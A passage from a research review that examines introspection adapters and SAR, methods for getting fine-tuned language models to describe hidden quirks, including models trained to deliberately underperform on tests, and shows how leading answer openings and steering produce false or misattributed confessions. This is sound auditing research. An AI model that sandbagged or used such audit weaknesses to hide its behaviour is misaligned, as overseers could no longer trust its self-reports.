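So the reports depended on what the model had learned. Someone who had only read the data might have wrongly said after 10 steps that the model switches to French. But the test covers only one behaviour, and the jump happened between just two of the saved versions.

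A report would be more useful still if it predicted behaviour that isn't in the training data. The model trained on false trivia also gives false answers to other kinds of question, under certain instructions. The judge classed 420 of this model's 500 SAR reports as broad because they described a general tendency ("I tend to say things that are not true") instead of repeating the training examples. But the raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels, or 36% counting only the human raters' votes. On that basis, between 110 and 150 of the 420 reports would count as broad.

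Correcting the judge's counts with the raters' votes reversed the result for the model that names former German cities. The judge had counted 37 broad reports for the introspection adapter and 13 for SAR, but the corrected estimates are about 4 and 11.

It is also unclear how much we can learn from the surviving reports that we couldn't infer from the training data. Anyone who read thousands of false trivia answers might guess that a model trained on them would say false things elsewhere. A fair baseline would be to give another language model the same data and ask how a model trained on it would behave.

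### Describing itself or decoding its weights

Soon after *Introspection Adapters* appeared, bigsnarfdude (2026) asked in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language* whether the adapters were just activation probes that answer in words. A probe is a small program trained to read some property from a model's activations. If an adapter works like one, it puts into words a trace that fine-tuning left in the model, and the "I" in its answer means very little.

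Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires privileged access. In the abstract of the conference version, Shenoy and colleagues use "introspect" more loosely, to mean faithfully describing one's own behaviour in words. A successful decoder could meet that standard. So could a system that fits the definition in a follow-up, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the goal is to answer questions about how a difference in weights changes behaviour.

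Some of the results look like decoding. With the introspection adapter, a model that inserted French phrases could describe itself perfectly, while one that switched to French couldn't do so at all. A general ability to describe oneself should have helped with both. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used a LoRA adapter with a different rank, strength and range of layers to teach a model to insert French phrases, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10, while SAR's hit rate stayed between 0.61 and 0.81.

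The introspection adapter also filled in details from its own training. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to deliberately do badly on tests. In 33.0% of their answers, the models said they deliberately underperformed in some way, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without this behaviour. But they got the details wrong, typically saying that they failed at a certain topic unless the prompt included a password, as the copies in the adapter's training set did.

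Other results suggest that the adapter does little of the translating. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter for Qwen3 14B with one fixed vector, added at a single layer, and the rate of correct reports was still 2.38 times as high as without an adapter. Because the vector is the same for every model, it contains no information about any one model's quirk, so the model's own layers must have turned the trace into words. A rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

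Shenoy and colleagues also looked at which words the intermediate layers favoured in a copy of the model that adds caution labels. Words related to this quirk appeared there even without the adapter, but faded before the last layers. With the adapter, they lasted long enough to reach the answer. The researchers conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already had.

They found another sign of this when they trained an adapter on copies of an AuditBench model and then applied it to the original, which had no further fine-tuning for the adapter to decode. The model reported its hidden behaviour in 8% of answers in one case and 10% in another, compared with none before. To rule out lucky guesses, they would also need to know how often models without those behaviours report them when given the same adapter.

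Most plausibly, the model does most of the decoding and the adapter gets it to put the result into words. This still falls short of a model recognising something about itself. SAR's second term pushes the model towards French while it describes itself, much like the stimulation in Lindsey's example about love. For a comparison outside fine-tuning, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* uses a tiny adapter to help a model explain an activation pattern that experimenters feed into it in place of a word. A model can describe such a pattern even if the pattern is not a fact about how the model behaves.

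However, adding the behaviour direction to a model's activations isn't enough for SAR. When Kutsyk and Zieliński did this to the French-switching model without training an adapter, their best setting produced a correct English report for 8% of questions.

Shenoy and colleagues could use models they already have to test more directly whether the adapter reports what a model was trained to do or how it behaves. Some copies were trained to show a quirk rarely and did not show it at all when the researchers checked, but the "correct" description still included the quirk. If the adapter reports the quirk in held-out copies like these, it is detecting what the training data was meant to teach, whereas if it reports only quirks that the copies show, it is describing their behaviour.

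### Answers that begin with "Yes. One thing..."

Once a model has written "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I", the natural way to continue is to name something unusual. If the model has a strong hidden behaviour, it may describe that. If it has none, it will probably make something up, because "nothing" no longer fits the sentence.

Some of SAR's 37 training questions have answers that start with "No", but these also lead into an admission. When asked whether it is guaranteed to behave like a standard assistant, the model learns to reply "No. A more accurate concern is that, on occasion, I". The experimenters didn't supply any openings when they tested SAR, but the adapter had already been trained to make the model produce them itself.

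An informal study posted on LessWrong in August 2026, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, supplied openings to Llama models directly. With the introspection adapter attached, a misleading opening nearly always made a model with a real quirk report the wrong one, and a neutral opening led the base model to report a quirk, though it had none. The base model also made false reports without the adapter, so the opening alone can cause them.

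The same study found that a steering vector for the role of a spy, used instead of the adapter, led models to reveal their quirks about as often as the adapter did. This suggests that part of the adapter's effect may come from changing the character the model plays, but the evidence is thin. In the example given, a model trained to structure explanations as circular journeys said its conversations feel like a journey and come "full circle". That answer may display the quirk as much as describe it.

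Introspection adapters have a similar problem even without any opening. Every copy in the training set had a behaviour to report, so "I have no unusual behaviours" was never the right answer. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the base model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the training set. Researchers could address this by adding copies fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, with "nothing unusual" as the correct report, and then measuring how often the adapter invents a behaviour for new copies of that kind.

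Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had a particular behaviour. With the adapter, the model answered that question correctly more than 90% of the time. This format lets the model answer no, but the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before asking about it.
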